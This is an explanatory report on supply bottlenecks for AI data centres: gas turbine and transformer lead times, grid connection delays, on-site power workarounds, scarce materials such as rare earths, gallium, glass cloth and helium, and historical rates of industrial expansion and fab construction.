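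The average wait for a gas turbine in the United States is even longer, at six years, according to Aurora Tenorio, an analyst at Wood Mackenzie. Tenorio told Reuters that buyers and suppliers are mostly discussing 2030 and 2031. An order placed in late 2026 that took the full six years would arrive in 2032, the year that *AI Data Centers Turn to Industrial Boilers and Steam Turbines for Power* (Robb, 2026) also gives. Buyers who reserved early get their turbines sooner. The oil company Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft, according to *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

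Some of this demand may disappear. GE Vernova expects at least 90 of its 150 gigawatts at the end of 2027 to be firm orders. Most of the rest would be slot reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule and commit the customer to less. Developers who are unsure of their sites may also be reserving more than they will use. Still, customers have already paid a lot up front. GE Vernova has a contract for slightly less than 8 gigawatts, about 40% of its current annual output, at a single SoftBank project in Ohio. It has already collected more than half of the contract's value, although large shipments will not begin until 2028.

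#### The parts that take longest

The slowest parts to make are usually the blades and vanes in the hottest section of the turbine. The gas flowing over them is hotter than the metal's melting point, so each blade needs narrow internal channels for cooling air. A foundry first makes a ceramic core in the shape of those channels and moulds wax around it in the shape of the blade. It then coats the wax in layers of ceramic, melts the wax out and pours a nickel alloy into the gap under vacuum.

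For the most demanding blades, the foundry then draws the mould slowly out of the furnace so that the metal solidifies from one end as a single crystal. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and under heat and load it gradually stretches and cracks along the boundaries between them. Afterwards, workers dissolve the ceramic core with chemicals, drill cooling holes, inspect the blade with X-rays and apply a heat-resistant coating. A flaw at any step can ruin the part. Only a few foundries can do this work at scale, and they also supply jet engine makers, so the turbine industry competes with aviation for castings and the scarce metals in the alloys.

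The rotor is also slow to make. Its discs start as very large ingots, which a forge presses into shape and heat-treats. The forge then tests the discs for internal cracks, because a disc that broke at full speed would destroy the turbine. Few forges have big enough presses. A turbine maker can add assembly halls within a couple of years but may still have to wait for blades and discs.

GE Vernova's schedule is consistent with this. Strazik said that about 80% of the equipment needed to produce 30 gigawatts a year would be in the company's factories by the end of 2027, and that new machines typically take six to twelve months to reach their planned output. Yet the company expects only 24 gigawatts in 2028 and does not plan to reach 30 until 2030. The remaining equipment may explain part of the gap, and castings, forgings and the training of new workers probably explain the rest.

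More suppliers are entering the gas turbine market. The Italian company Ansaldo Energia, for example, is returning to the United States (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). A new supplier helps most if it brings its own casting capacity. If it buys blades from the same foundries as other makers, some of its turbines will replace ones those makers would have built.

Owners can also get more power from their existing turbines, for instance by fitting better blades. But these upgrades use the same scarce parts as new turbines, and Strazik said that new turbines could sometimes take priority in the near term.

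### Transformers and switchgear

A power station needs a transformer to raise the voltage of its electricity for long-distance lines, and a data centre needs others to lower it again. Switchgear, which includes circuit breakers, connects and disconnects parts of the system and cuts the current when there is a fault. A project that lacks either can't run, even if its turbines and chips have arrived.

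In mid-2026, large power transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers took two to three years to arrive in Europe and North America, about twice as long as in 2019. These figures come from the consultancy Rystad Energy, as reported in Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*. Some large transformers took three to six years, while standard medium-voltage switchgear took 24 to 32 weeks. In November 2026, Chen Li wrote that lead times for large transformers often exceed three to four years, and Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* mentioned waits of more than three years.

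An older, widely repeated pair of figures comes from a Wood Mackenzie survey in the second quarter of 2025, in which US lead times averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. In the same survey, Wood Mackenzie estimated that supply fell 30% short of US demand for power transformers that year, according to POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. Andreas Schierenbeck, chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer maker, spoke of waits of up to 40 months in S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (January 2026).

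Transformers take a long time to arrive partly because manufacturers have to wait for the specialised machines they need to expand production. In pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026), a Hitachi Energy executive said that factory equipment can take two to four years to get, especially for large transformers. He added that many transformers have to be designed for a specific project, that new engineers take time to train, and that the special steel for transformer cores is hard to obtain.

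Manufacturers are adding transformer factories. Siemens Energy expects its first US plant for large power transformers to begin production in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy is building a $457 million plant in Virginia that should be the country's largest by 2028. In its *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (mid-2026), Rystad Energy expects world capacity to grow by over 10% by 2028 and thinks lead times could start to fall within a year of the report. It still warns buyers not to assume that the worst is over, since new factories may start late or demand may outgrow them.

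Some people doubt that there is a real shortage of transformers. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer within 12 to 14 months of the customer approving the engineering drawings. He thinks the bottleneck is utilities' purchasing rules, which keep them from considering unfamiliar suppliers. Tarver profits when utilities buy through brokers, but some evidence supports his view. The Chinese manufacturer JSHP has reportedly delivered very large transformers to the United States in about a year, while some American and European factories quoted three to six years.

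Buying from new suppliers is therefore the fastest way to ease the transformer shortage, but politics may limit it. In August 2026, the White House declared a national emergency over threats to the US grid from foreign-made electrical equipment, according to RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*. If the government restricts imports from China, American buyers could lose some of the quickest deliveries. Even a developer who gets a transformer in 12 months may still have to wait for breakers or cable.

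### Grid connection

Before a data centre connects to the grid, the utility or grid operator has to check how the new load would affect the rest of the network. Engineers simulate power flows on peak days and during faults, such as the sudden loss of a line or a power station. If a line would overload, someone has to pay for a stronger one before the data centre can draw its full power. If a developer withdraws a project, engineers may have to repeat the studies for others in the queue, because the withdrawal changes which upgrades the network needs. AI might speed up the studies, and data centres that can cut their demand at peak times might need fewer upgrades.

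Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that a typical US power plant completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from connection request to operation, up from less than two years in 2008. Most of the extra time comes from steps that don't involve manufacturing. New transmission lines need land, approval from each state they cross and an agreement about who pays. A company can't shorten these steps by ordering more equipment, though it can choose a site where the grid has spare capacity.

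Public authorities can also stop grid connections. Texas, which has attracted many data centres, paused grid approvals for them in August 2026. In October, dpa-AFX reported construction freezes on new data centres in parts of the United States where grids and power stations had reached their limits. Even if the turbines and transformers are ready, a developer who needs an approval during such a pause has to wait, move the project, or try to run it without the grid.

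### How developers work around the wait

Power is the best-documented example of companies working around a bottleneck in AI hardware. Developers who can't wait for a large turbine or a grid connection are buying whatever can produce firm power sooner. They accept expensive or inefficient equipment because the chips it powers are so expensive. Even if on-site power cost three times as much as a standard turbine, it would add less than a tenth to the $50–60 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre.

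*Converted jet engines.* In April 2026, the AI infrastructure company Crusoe ordered 13 turbines based on GE Aerospace jet engines, with a total capacity of 650 megawatts, and described the order as a way to scale fast. Using smaller turbines, at 50 megawatts each, also reduces the backup a site needs. If two of the 13 were out of service, the site would still have 550 megawatts. A site with two 325-megawatt turbines would lose half its power if one stopped, so a developer without a grid connection would have to buy a third. However, the supply of suitable engines is limited, and Tenorio told Reuters that there are questions about how well converted engines cope with continuous operation.

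*Second-hand turbines.* Zach Machuca, whose firm buys power equipment for data centre developers, puts the price of a well-maintained used turbine at $1.5–1.7 million per megawatt and that of a refurbished one at about $1.3 million. New turbines cost $2–2.5 million per megawatt. Small used machines can be much cheaper. Two 14.5-megawatt turbines recently sold for $12.5 million, while new ones would have cost about $35 million and taken five years to arrive. Developers sometimes put more than 100 small turbines on one site and mix brands, which complicates maintenance.

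Used machines may come with incomplete maintenance records, a short remaining life and poor long-term service, but the bigger problem is that there are few of them. Buying a used turbine adds to the world's generating capacity only if the turbine was mothballed and returns to service.

*Gas engines* work like very large car engines and typically produce up to about 20 megawatts each. The Finnish manufacturer Wärtsilä has booked around 3 gigawatts of orders from US data centres since spring 2025. Anders Lindberg, who heads its energy business, attributes the demand to lead times. Engines start quickly and a site can add them one by one, but a one-gigawatt data centre would need at least 50, plus spares.

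A fuel cell turns gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so it emits very little of the nitrogen oxides that make air permits hard to get. Bloom Energy, the best-known supplier, promised Oracle in 2025 that it could power an entire data centre within 90 days. It also planned to double its factory capacity to 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026. Fuel cells generally cost more to buy than engines, and owners must replace the cells after several years.

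*Boilers with steam turbines.* Robb reported that developers are also turning to factory-built boilers that produce steam for a turbine. Many companies can make these simple boilers, and the arrangement avoids the difficult castings of a gas turbine. But small steam plants turn perhaps a third of the energy in gas into electricity, compared with about 60% for the best large gas plants, so a site with boilers may need nearly twice as much gas. Steam turbines could also become the next bottleneck. RAND lists them among the generation components with the most vulnerable supply chains.

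*Solar panels with batteries* need neither gas nor an air permit, and builders can finish a large solar farm within one to two years once they have the land and permits. But solar panels in a sunny place produce only about a quarter of their rated power on average. Supplying a steady 100 megawatts would therefore take at least 400 megawatts of panels, covering roughly 800 hectares, and about 1,600 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through 16 hours without much sun. If the panels cost $1 per watt and the batteries $200 per kilowatt-hour, the system would cost $7.2 million per megawatt of steady power, about three times as much as a turbine, though it would have no fuel costs. It would still fail in a cloudy week, so most sites would keep gas generators as backup.

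Options that burn gas need a pipeline with spare capacity, which can take years to build, and their exhaust can be a problem for neighbours. According to dpa's *4,1 Milliarden* (2026), Christian Bruch, the chief executive of Siemens Energy, has questioned whether some on-site installations make sense if they cause noise and pollution. RAND found that projects that bypass the grid still use many of the same scarce components, so they may avoid permits and transmission limits but still face the equipment shortage. By 2030, supply disruptions could cut available generating capacity by 7% to 31% for grid-connected plants and by about 8% for on-site systems with batteries.

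No reliable figures exist for the combined supply from all these options, but the known orders allow a rough estimate. Wärtsilä's orders are about 2 gigawatts a year. Crusoe's jet engines add 0.65, and Bloom's factories would add 2 if they reached their planned capacity and sold everything to data centres. The total is less than 5 gigawatts a year, while turbine orders exceed production by 30 to 40 gigawatts. Even if other suppliers doubled that total, these options would fill only about a quarter of the gap. Noor Qureshi, an analyst at Enverus, likewise told Reuters that the second-hand market was unlikely to offset a meaningful share of the delays.

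The same 5 gigawatts equal more than a quarter of the 17 gigawatts of turbine demand that Jefferies attributes to US data centres alone in 2026. Developers with enough money can therefore keep some projects on schedule, while utilities with tighter budgets have to wait. Jim Matheson, who represents America's customer-owned electricity companies, said his members face unprecedented lead times and surging prices, and are also buying refurbished turbines.

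People, not AI, found these workarounds in response to long waits and high prices. Brokers looked for idle turbines, and engine makers sought data centres as customers. The power from these workarounds should therefore be counted in the baseline rather than credited to AI.

### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to avoid land and grid limits by putting data centres in space. A satellite in a suitable orbit stays in sunlight almost all the time, so it needs few batteries and no grid connection. Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in November 2025, would use lasers to link solar-powered satellites carrying TPUs. Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027.

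Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre. At 22% efficiency, a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 3.3 square kilometres of solar panels. It would also have to radiate a gigawatt of heat into space, because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. A flat radiator at 27°C sheds roughly 800 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so the data centre would need about 1.2 square kilometres of radiators. Engineers could spread this area over thousands of satellites, but then chips on different satellites would have to exchange data across the gaps.

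Launch costs matter most. If every kilowatt required 20 kilograms of satellite, the satellites for a gigawatt would weigh 20,000 tonnes. Launching them would cost $30 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, roughly the list price of a fully loaded Falcon Heavy rocket. It would cost $4 billion at $200 per kilogram, which Google thought possible by the mid-2030s. That is still more than new gas turbines cost for the same power, but satellites need no fuel.

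Orbital data centres are therefore unlikely to relieve the power shortage this decade. They could become useful in the 2030s if launch prices fall as far as Google hopes and if land, permits and grid connections on Earth remain as slow to obtain as they are now. But Jefferies forecasts that factories will be producing over 100 gigawatts of turbines a year by then, so the power shortage may have eased.

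Moving data centres to orbit would not increase the supply of chips. The satellites would need the same processors and HBM as data centres on the ground, from the same fabs. They might need more chips, because radiation causes errors and damage, and failed chips are hard to replace in orbit.

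## Which materials are scarce, and why

Chips, turbines and transformers contain materials that are hard to get. A material can be scarce because there is too little of it in the ground (geological scarcity), because too few plants can refine or purify it (processing scarcity), or because a government withholds it (political scarcity). Finding a deposit and opening a mine can take well over a decade. Building a refinery usually takes a few years, provided someone knows how. A government can lift or reimpose an export ban overnight.

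Geological scarcity matters least for AI hardware in this decade. The US Geological Survey publishes yearly summaries of the world's minerals, including Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026), Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026) and Goodin's *Helium and Rare Gases* (2026). Dividing the known deposits by the output for 2025 gives the last column:

| Material | Output in 2025 | Known deposits | Years of supply |
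|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | 390,000 tonnes | over 75 million tonnes | over 190 |
| Gallium | 900 tonnes | over 1 million tonnes | over 1,100 |
| Helium | 190 million cubic metres | about 40 billion cubic metres | about 210 |

Much of this would be too expensive to extract, especially the gallium, which makes up only about 50 parts per million of bauxite, the ore of aluminium. But even a tenth of each would last into the 2040s at current output.

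AI companies can also afford high prices. At the average US import price, the world's entire primary gallium output in 2025 was worth about $520 million, less than NVIDIA's data-centre business now takes in in half a day. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) estimates that tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. High material prices are therefore unlikely to stop the production of AI hardware, though it could stop if nobody is able or allowed to sell a small part it needs.

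### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals. Neodymium and praseodymium make very strong permanent magnets, and small additions of dysprosium and terbium keep the magnets working when they get hot. These magnets allow motors to be compact and precise. A large fab has thousands of these motors, in its machines and in the vehicles that carry wafers between them.

Despite their name, rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust. They are hard to separate because they react in nearly the same ways. A refinery dissolves the ore and passes the solution through a long series of tanks, each making it only slightly purer. China mined 69% of the world's rare earths in 2025, but IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* puts China's share of refining above 90% and its share of permanent magnets at almost 95%.

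The United States mined rare earth ore for years but could refine little of it. In 2021 it mined 42,400 tonnes and exported 45,700 tonnes of ore and compounds. Its production of refined compounds and metals rose from 95 tonnes in 2022 to 8,900 tonnes in 2025, so a shortage of processing capacity can ease within a few years. Refining of heavy rare earths, the group that includes dysprosium and terbium, is further behind. At least five American companies were developing capacity for it in 2025, according to Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026), but none steadily produced commercial quantities.

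Some materials are also scarce for political reasons. In April 2025, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and some carmakers had to slow or stop production. In October it added controls on five more elements and on foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, but it suspended these new controls a month later. The suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April controls remain, though China has begun to give some exporters general licences.

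China also prolongs the processing shortage through its 2023 ban on exports of refining technology (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Only one company outside China supplies the equipment for an important treatment that improves magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the usual cost. The IEA found that existing and planned refineries outside China could handle about two thirds of the ore that countries there expect to mine by 2035, while planned magnet production would use only a third.

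The IEA estimates that closing these gaps would cost around $60 billion over ten years, which is about what TSMC plans to invest in 2026 alone. But refinery investors have to worry about prices as well as construction. The price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide fell from $124 per kilogram in 2022 to $55 in 2024, and a refinery outside China costs about 50% more to run than one in China.

### TSMC's search for other motors

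In October 2025, TSMC's Cliff Hou said that the company had one to two years of rare-earth supplies but that moving to non-Chinese suppliers would take time, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says China's rare-earth export restrictions will have limited short-term impact* (2025). A year later, industry executives said TSMC had asked suppliers about using motors without rare earths in factory automation equipment, according to The Standard's *TSMC seeks factory-equipment alternatives to thwart China's rare earths grip, sources say* (2026). The talks were at an early stage and had not led to a broad rollout. TSMC declined to comment.

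Such motors already exist. Induction motors use electric currents instead of permanent magnets, and other designs use magnets made of ferrite, a cheap iron-based ceramic. They differ in size, efficiency and precision, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is seeking chipmaking equipment that doesn't contain Chinese rare-earth magnets* (2026) explains. A larger motor may be acceptable in a conveyor but would be much harder to fit into the part of a lithography machine that positions a wafer to within nanometres. Automation equipment is probably the easiest place for TSMC to start.

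#### Why fabs have to requalify materials

Before a fab adopts a new material or part, it has to *requalify* its process, which means testing that the change doesn't harm the chips. A different motor might vibrate more or shed particles. A chemical from a new supplier might contain traces of a metal that damages transistors. The process has more than 1,000 steps, so engineers may not discover defects caused by a small change until the wafer is finished.

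Engineers therefore run trial wafers with the new material, compare their yields with those of ordinary wafers, and stress the finished chips with heat and voltage to find early failures. If each trial wafer spends four months in the fab, two rounds of trials followed by 1,000 hours of stress tests would take more than nine months, even without setbacks. A motor that never comes near a wafer would need less testing than a chemical that touches one.

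Fabs prefer to make such changes when they introduce a new process. TSMC removed Chinese machines from its 2nm lines during startup because it could then requalify suppliers without disturbing established production, according to Business Standard's *TSMC phases out Chinese equipment from 2-nm plants amid US policy risks* (2025). A substitute that is ready today may therefore have to wait for the next process generation.

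### Gallium

AI processors are made of silicon, but the equipment around them uses gallium. Gallium arsenide is used in lasers, including some that send data through optical fibres, and gallium nitride is used in efficient power chips. Silicon can replace these compounds in some uses, but there is no effective substitute for them in many defence applications.

China produced 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025. Most of it is a by-product of processing bauxite, so a new supplier can add a recovery unit to an existing plant instead of opening a mine. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped primary production between 2013 and 2016. Schnebele estimates that plants outside China could still make about 120 tonnes a year, about six times the 19 tonnes that American manufacturers reported using in 2025. Those plants made only about 9 tonnes that year, and some of the idle ones may be costly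 to restart.

China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. The suspension runs until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), but exporters still need licences. Although the ban was in force for most of 2025, American imports of gallium metal rose from 11 to 25 tonnes that year, and the average price rose only about 30%. Since China makes nearly all primary gallium, much of this metal probably came from China through other countries, or from foreign stocks and recycled scrap.

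In spring 2026, gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. Stockpiles would soften the effects of a future export ban, and they are cheap because the quantities are small. The IEA estimates that countries other than the dominant supplier could hold reserves of 11 high-risk materials for less than $900 million a year in total.

### Glass cloth and build-up film

Each accelerator package sits on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects it to the rest of the server. The core of the substrate is resin reinforced with glass cloth. Ordinary glass expands more than silicon when heated, so a large package could bend and crack its solder joints. T-glass expands less and is stiffer. Its main ingredients, silica and alumina, are abundant, but few companies can melt them, spin them into fine, even yarn and weave the yarn without flaws.

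The Japanese company Nittobo plans to triple its T-glass capacity between the financial years ending in March 2026 and March 2029, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B* (2026). That is growth of about 44% a year, but Nittobo's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said that "even this expansion will not be enough". TrendForce also reports that Nittobo has around 90% of the market and will not have new capacity before mid-2027.

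The shortage has little to do with money. Nittobo is spending about $550 million to expand production of semiconductor materials, a small sum for its biggest customers. Nittobo plans no further price increases, so buyers compete by booking early. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have reportedly booked most of its best cloth for 2026, and Apple sent executives to Japan to negotiate for a share.

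Other companies are starting to help. Tom's Hardware reports that Nan Ya, a Taiwanese manufacturer, should weave about 20% of Nittobo's cloth by 2027. That eases the shortage of weaving capacity, but not of furnaces to make the glass. Taiwan Glass is expanding too, but CENS reported that only Nittobo had the scale, process control and quality certification for the most demanding cloth. Even Nittobo's cloth has to pass customers' tests. TrendForce reports that Nittobo has been adjusting one new cloth after makers of circuit-board materials tried samples. Substrate makers and chip designers then have to test their own products.

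Manufacturers build the fine wiring on both sides of the core in layers, with an insulating film between them. Nearly all of them use Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), named after its Japanese manufacturer. Counterpoint Research expected a 20% shortfall in ABF substrates and no entirely new plants before 2027. This forecast covers finished substrates, so it doesn't show that the film itself is scarce.

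Substrates with a solid glass core could eventually replace those with woven cloth. They are stiff and very flat, and expand about as much as silicon when heated. But SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, begins its growth forecast for them only in 2028. Until then, production of large packages depends mainly on how fast Nittobo can add capacity.

### Helium

Fabs use helium to carry heat away from wafers during etching, because it conducts heat well and reacts with almost nothing. Producers separate it from natural gas. In 2025 the United States supplied 81 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres, and Qatar supplied 63 million.

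War in the Middle East interrupted Qatar's helium supply in 2026. The Ras Laffan gas complex, where Qatar produces its helium, stopped producing liquefied gas and associated products on 2 March, according to The Oregon Group (2026), and the Strait of Hormuz closed to shipping. Customers could not get the helium, although it was still in the ground and no government had restricted its export. The closure also disrupted the supply of sulphur, which manufacturers use to make the acid for refining copper and rare earths. In October the US government designated helium a critical material because of its role in chipmaking, according to the Department of Energy's *Learn more about Supply Chains* page.

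Losing all of Qatar's helium would cut world supply by a third, but chipmakers could probably outbid many other users. In the United States, semiconductors, fibre optics and controlled atmospheres together account for only 17% of helium consumption, the same share as balloons and other lifting uses. Large American users rarely recycle helium, though closed-loop systems are becoming more common. Six new helium operations opened in the United States in 2025, but the country's sales rose by only about 1%.

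Neon buyers found new sources more easily than helium buyers did. Chipmakers use neon in the lasers of DUV machines, and Russia and Ukraine were major suppliers before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Supply from both countries has been limited since, yet American consumption rose from 180 million litres in 2021 to 230 million in 2025 as imports doubled. Companies extract neon from air, so they can build new plants in many countries, while most helium producers need a suitable gas field.

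### Copper

Copper comes closest to geological scarcity. The IEA expects supply from existing and planned mines to be 25% below demand in 2035. The world has more ore, but new mines take many years to open, and AI tools for finding deposits would not eliminate the time needed for permits and construction.

Mining limits supply, and smelters have spare capacity. Mining companies normally pay smelters a fee to turn their concentrated ore into metal. The benchmark fee for 2026 was zero, the lowest ever agreed, because too many smelters were competing for too little ore. Smelters outside China were using less than 70% of their capacity by 2025. If these smelters close, minor metals could also become scarcer, since copper, zinc and lead smelters recover many of them as by-products.

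AI needs little copper compared with the rest of the economy. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre contains 30,000 tonnes of it. By the upper estimate, the EUV machines shipped in 2027 could support building 24 gigawatts a year, which would take 720,000 tonnes. That is less than 3% of the roughly 27 million tonnes of refined copper the world uses each year.

Copper accounts for 10–15% of the price of transformers and cables, so doubling its price would make them 10–15% more expensive. Developers could afford this, and could use aluminium for some cables and windings. Aluminium conducts only about 60% as well, so the cables have to be thicker. The shortfall may also shrink. A year earlier, the IEA had projected a shortfall of 30% for 2035, but new mining projects in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia have since advanced.

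### Metals for gas turbines

Gas turbines need rarer metals in much smaller amounts. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the report from a spring 2026 workshop on the turbine supply chain at Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists cobalt, yttrium, hafnium, rhenium and tungsten carbide among the materials of concern. Cobalt and rhenium help nickel alloys stay strong at high temperatures, and hafnium improves both alloys and coatings. Manufacturers use tungsten carbide to cut hard alloys and protect surfaces from wear. The workshop's participants, about 70 people, discussed alternative materials, more recycling and more refining within the United States.

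Several of these metals have become much more expensive. Cobalt prices rose by around 130%, largely because the Democratic Republic of the Congo restricted exports, and tungsten prices increased sixfold. Rhenium is mostly a by-product of copper and molybdenum mining, so a higher price does little to increase its supply.

Metals are still not the main reason customers wait years for turbines. In POWER's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030*, John Shingledecker and Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute said that raw materials were generally available. They too blamed the shortage of forgings and blades, which cheaper cobalt would not relieve.

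#### How manufacturers stretched their yttrium

Yttrium became hard to get after China included it in its April 2025 export controls. Turbine makers coat blades with zirconium oxide to protect them from heat, and a little yttrium oxide keeps the coating from cracking as the blades heat up and cool down. The average price of yttrium oxide rose by 42% in 2025, according to USGS's *Yttrium* (2026), but a Reuters report from early 2026 is headlined *Yttrium Prices Jump 69-Fold As US Aerospace, Semiconductor Firms Suffer Shortage*. The two figures probably cover different markets and periods, since prices outside China rose far above Chinese ones.

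Manufacturers first used their stocks. GE Vernova had enough yttrium to last into 2026 and worked with the US government to get more, according to Reuters reporting in The Western Journal's *China's Stranglehold on Rare Metal Is Wreaking Havoc on America's Jet Engine* (2026). Oerlikon, a coating supplier, recycled yttrium oxide from its own production. Other suppliers tested coating technology from the 1970s and 1980s that uses magnesium or calcium instead of yttrium.

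Some coating suppliers rationed material or temporarily stopped production. But in February 2026, about ten months after the controls began, aerospace supply-chain specialist Kevin Michaels said low inventories had not yet reduced jet engine production. Manufacturers could not have continued this way indefinitely, because stocks run out and recycling factory waste does not recover the yttrium already on finished blades. The older coatings also tend to break down sooner at high temperatures, so turbine makers would have to test them thoroughly before using them in new machines.

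## How quickly industrial capacity expands

Jet engine makers got through the yttrium shortage with stocks, recycling and older coatings, but none of these adds lasting capacity. Other industries can help us judge how fast the supply of AI hardware could grow, because some have expanded when someone would pay almost anything for their output. A convenient measure of growth is the *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to grow to twice its size. If an industry's output rises from 10 units a year to 80 in three years, it has doubled three times, so its doubling time is one year.

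### The fastest expansions

*Aircraft and Equipment*, a collection of US Army Air Forces statistics, gives factory deliveries of military aircraft for each month of the Second World War. The ship figures come from the US Maritime Commission, which ran wartime merchant shipbuilding, the solar panel figures from the China Photovoltaic Industry Association, and the vaccine figures from Our World in Data, a research site that tracked vaccinations. These three sets are rounded totals, so they are less precise than the aircraft figures. For AI data centres, the table uses NVIDIA's data-centre sales.

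| Expansion | Dates | Starting size | Final size | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft | 1940–1943 | 6,028 a year | 85,433 a year | 9 months | *Aircraft and Equipment* |
| US merchant ships, by 1943 mostly Liberty ships | 1941–1943 | about 1.1 million tons of carrying capacity a year | about 19 million tons a year | 6 months | US Maritime Commission |
| Chinese solar panels | 2020–2023 | about 125 gigawatts a year | about 500 gigawatts a year | 18 months | China Photovoltaic Industry Association |
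| Covid-19 vaccinations worldwide | January–June 2021 | about 0.1 billion doses a month | about 1.1 billion doses a month | 6 weeks | Our World in Data |
| AI data-centre hardware | autumn 2025–autumn 2026 | $51 billion a quarter | $107.6 billion a quarter | 11 months | NVIDIA |

Growth like this rarely lasts. US aircraft output was doubling about every 7 months in 1940–41, but by 1942–43 doubling took 14 months, and in 1944 output rose by only 12%. The number of aircraft understates the later growth, because factories were switching to larger planes. Trainers fell from 45% of deliveries in 1940 to 8% in 1944, while heavy bomber deliveries rose from 61 to more than 15,000.

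American aircraft makers could expand so quickly partly because about one in seven American workers was unemployed in 1940. The industry had fewer than 100,000 workers that January and about 2.1 million in late 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944). Many of the new workers were women who had never worked in a factory, so managers divided the work into simple steps. Airframe weight delivered per worker rose despite their inexperience, from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944. Chipmakers have no comparable reserve of labour, since the engineers who can run an EUV process already have jobs.

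The US government also took most of the financial risk. It paid for most of the new plants and owned about 90% of the country's aircraft manufacturing capacity by the end of the war. Chipmakers receive some subsidies, but they pay for most of their fabs themselves and have to find buyers for the wafers.

Even with all this help, a new factory took years to reach full output. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941. The plant delivered 24 B-24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. Ford knew more about mass production than almost anyone, but only about a tenth of its tools were suitable for making aircraft engines, and it had to redraw the B-24 from scratch. Design work on nearly every aircraft that the United States made in large numbers during the war had started before June 1940.

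Shipyards grew even faster than aircraft factories because they could build the same plain cargo vessel, the Liberty ship, again and again. The first one took about eight months, and a typical one in 1943 took about six weeks. Yards saved time by welding large sections separately and joining them on the slipway. Fabs also repeat one design thousands of times, but they have to build each layer of a chip on top of the previous one, so extra workers do little to shorten the months a wafer spends in the fab.

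Chinese solar companies could buy standard machines from many domestic suppliers, and local governments helped with land and loans. A company could double its output by installing a second set of the same machines. Chipmakers expand in much the same way, except that all their EUV machines come from ASML.

Governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses of COVID-19 vaccine before the trials were finished, so companies could prepare factories early, many of them existing pharmaceutical plants. The vaccines also required little active ingredient. Each adult dose of Pfizer's original vaccine contained 30 micrograms, so a billion doses needed only 30 kilograms. Chip designers also place large orders in advance, but chipmakers can convert only plants that already make similar chips.

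AI data centres are the case closest to chipmaking, and part of their growth came from diverting existing resources. AI chip designers outbid phone makers for wafers, and xAI put its Colossus data centre in an empty factory. NVIDIA's sales growth also reflects price increases, so the number of chips sold grew more slowly than the sales figures in the table. AI already uses nearly 60% of TSMC's 3nm wafers, so future growth will depend more on new fabs.

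### How long a fab takes

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) covers 635 fabs built on new sites worldwide between 1990 and 2020. On average, they started production 682 days after construction began. Japan was quickest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654, while the Americas averaged 736. The United States' average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan's was 642.

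A fab's size has surprisingly little effect on how long it takes to build. Fabs that could process at least 100,000 wafers a month took between 655 and 731 days to build on average, depending on the region. Crews can work on many parts of a large building at once, so a company in a hurry can more easily build a bigger fab than shorten construction.

Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the fab construction company Exyte, gives a larger gap between Taiwan and the West. According to his figures, reported by Semiconductor Digest, the time from permits and design to the first wafers is 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, while one very large fab in Taiwan took about 20. He was comparing typical Western projects with an unusually fast Taiwanese one, since VerWey's average for Taiwan is 21 months even without permits. Measured from the start of construction, American fabs in the 2010s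 took about 40% longer than Taiwanese ones.

The work has four main stages, which partly overlap:

| Stage | What happens | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Authorities approve the building, its water supply, its emissions and its chemicals | Reviews by several authorities |
| Building | Crews put up the structure and cleanroom | 30–40 million hours of work |
| Tool installation | Technicians place and connect about 2,000 machines | About 50 connections per machine, and late deliveries |
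| Process qualification | Engineers run trial wafers until the yield is good enough | Months for each wafer to pass through the fab |

The figures for work and machines are from Semiconductor Digest and are for a large modern fab. Completing 35 million hours of work in 20 months would take about 10,500 people, each working 2,000 hours a year. Such a fab needs roughly 100,000 connections for electricity, gases, water and chemicals. A leak or a speck of dirt in one of the purest gas lines can spoil wafers, so technicians must test the lines before starting the machines. VerWey notes that ASML ships a single EUV machine in 40 freight containers, which fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

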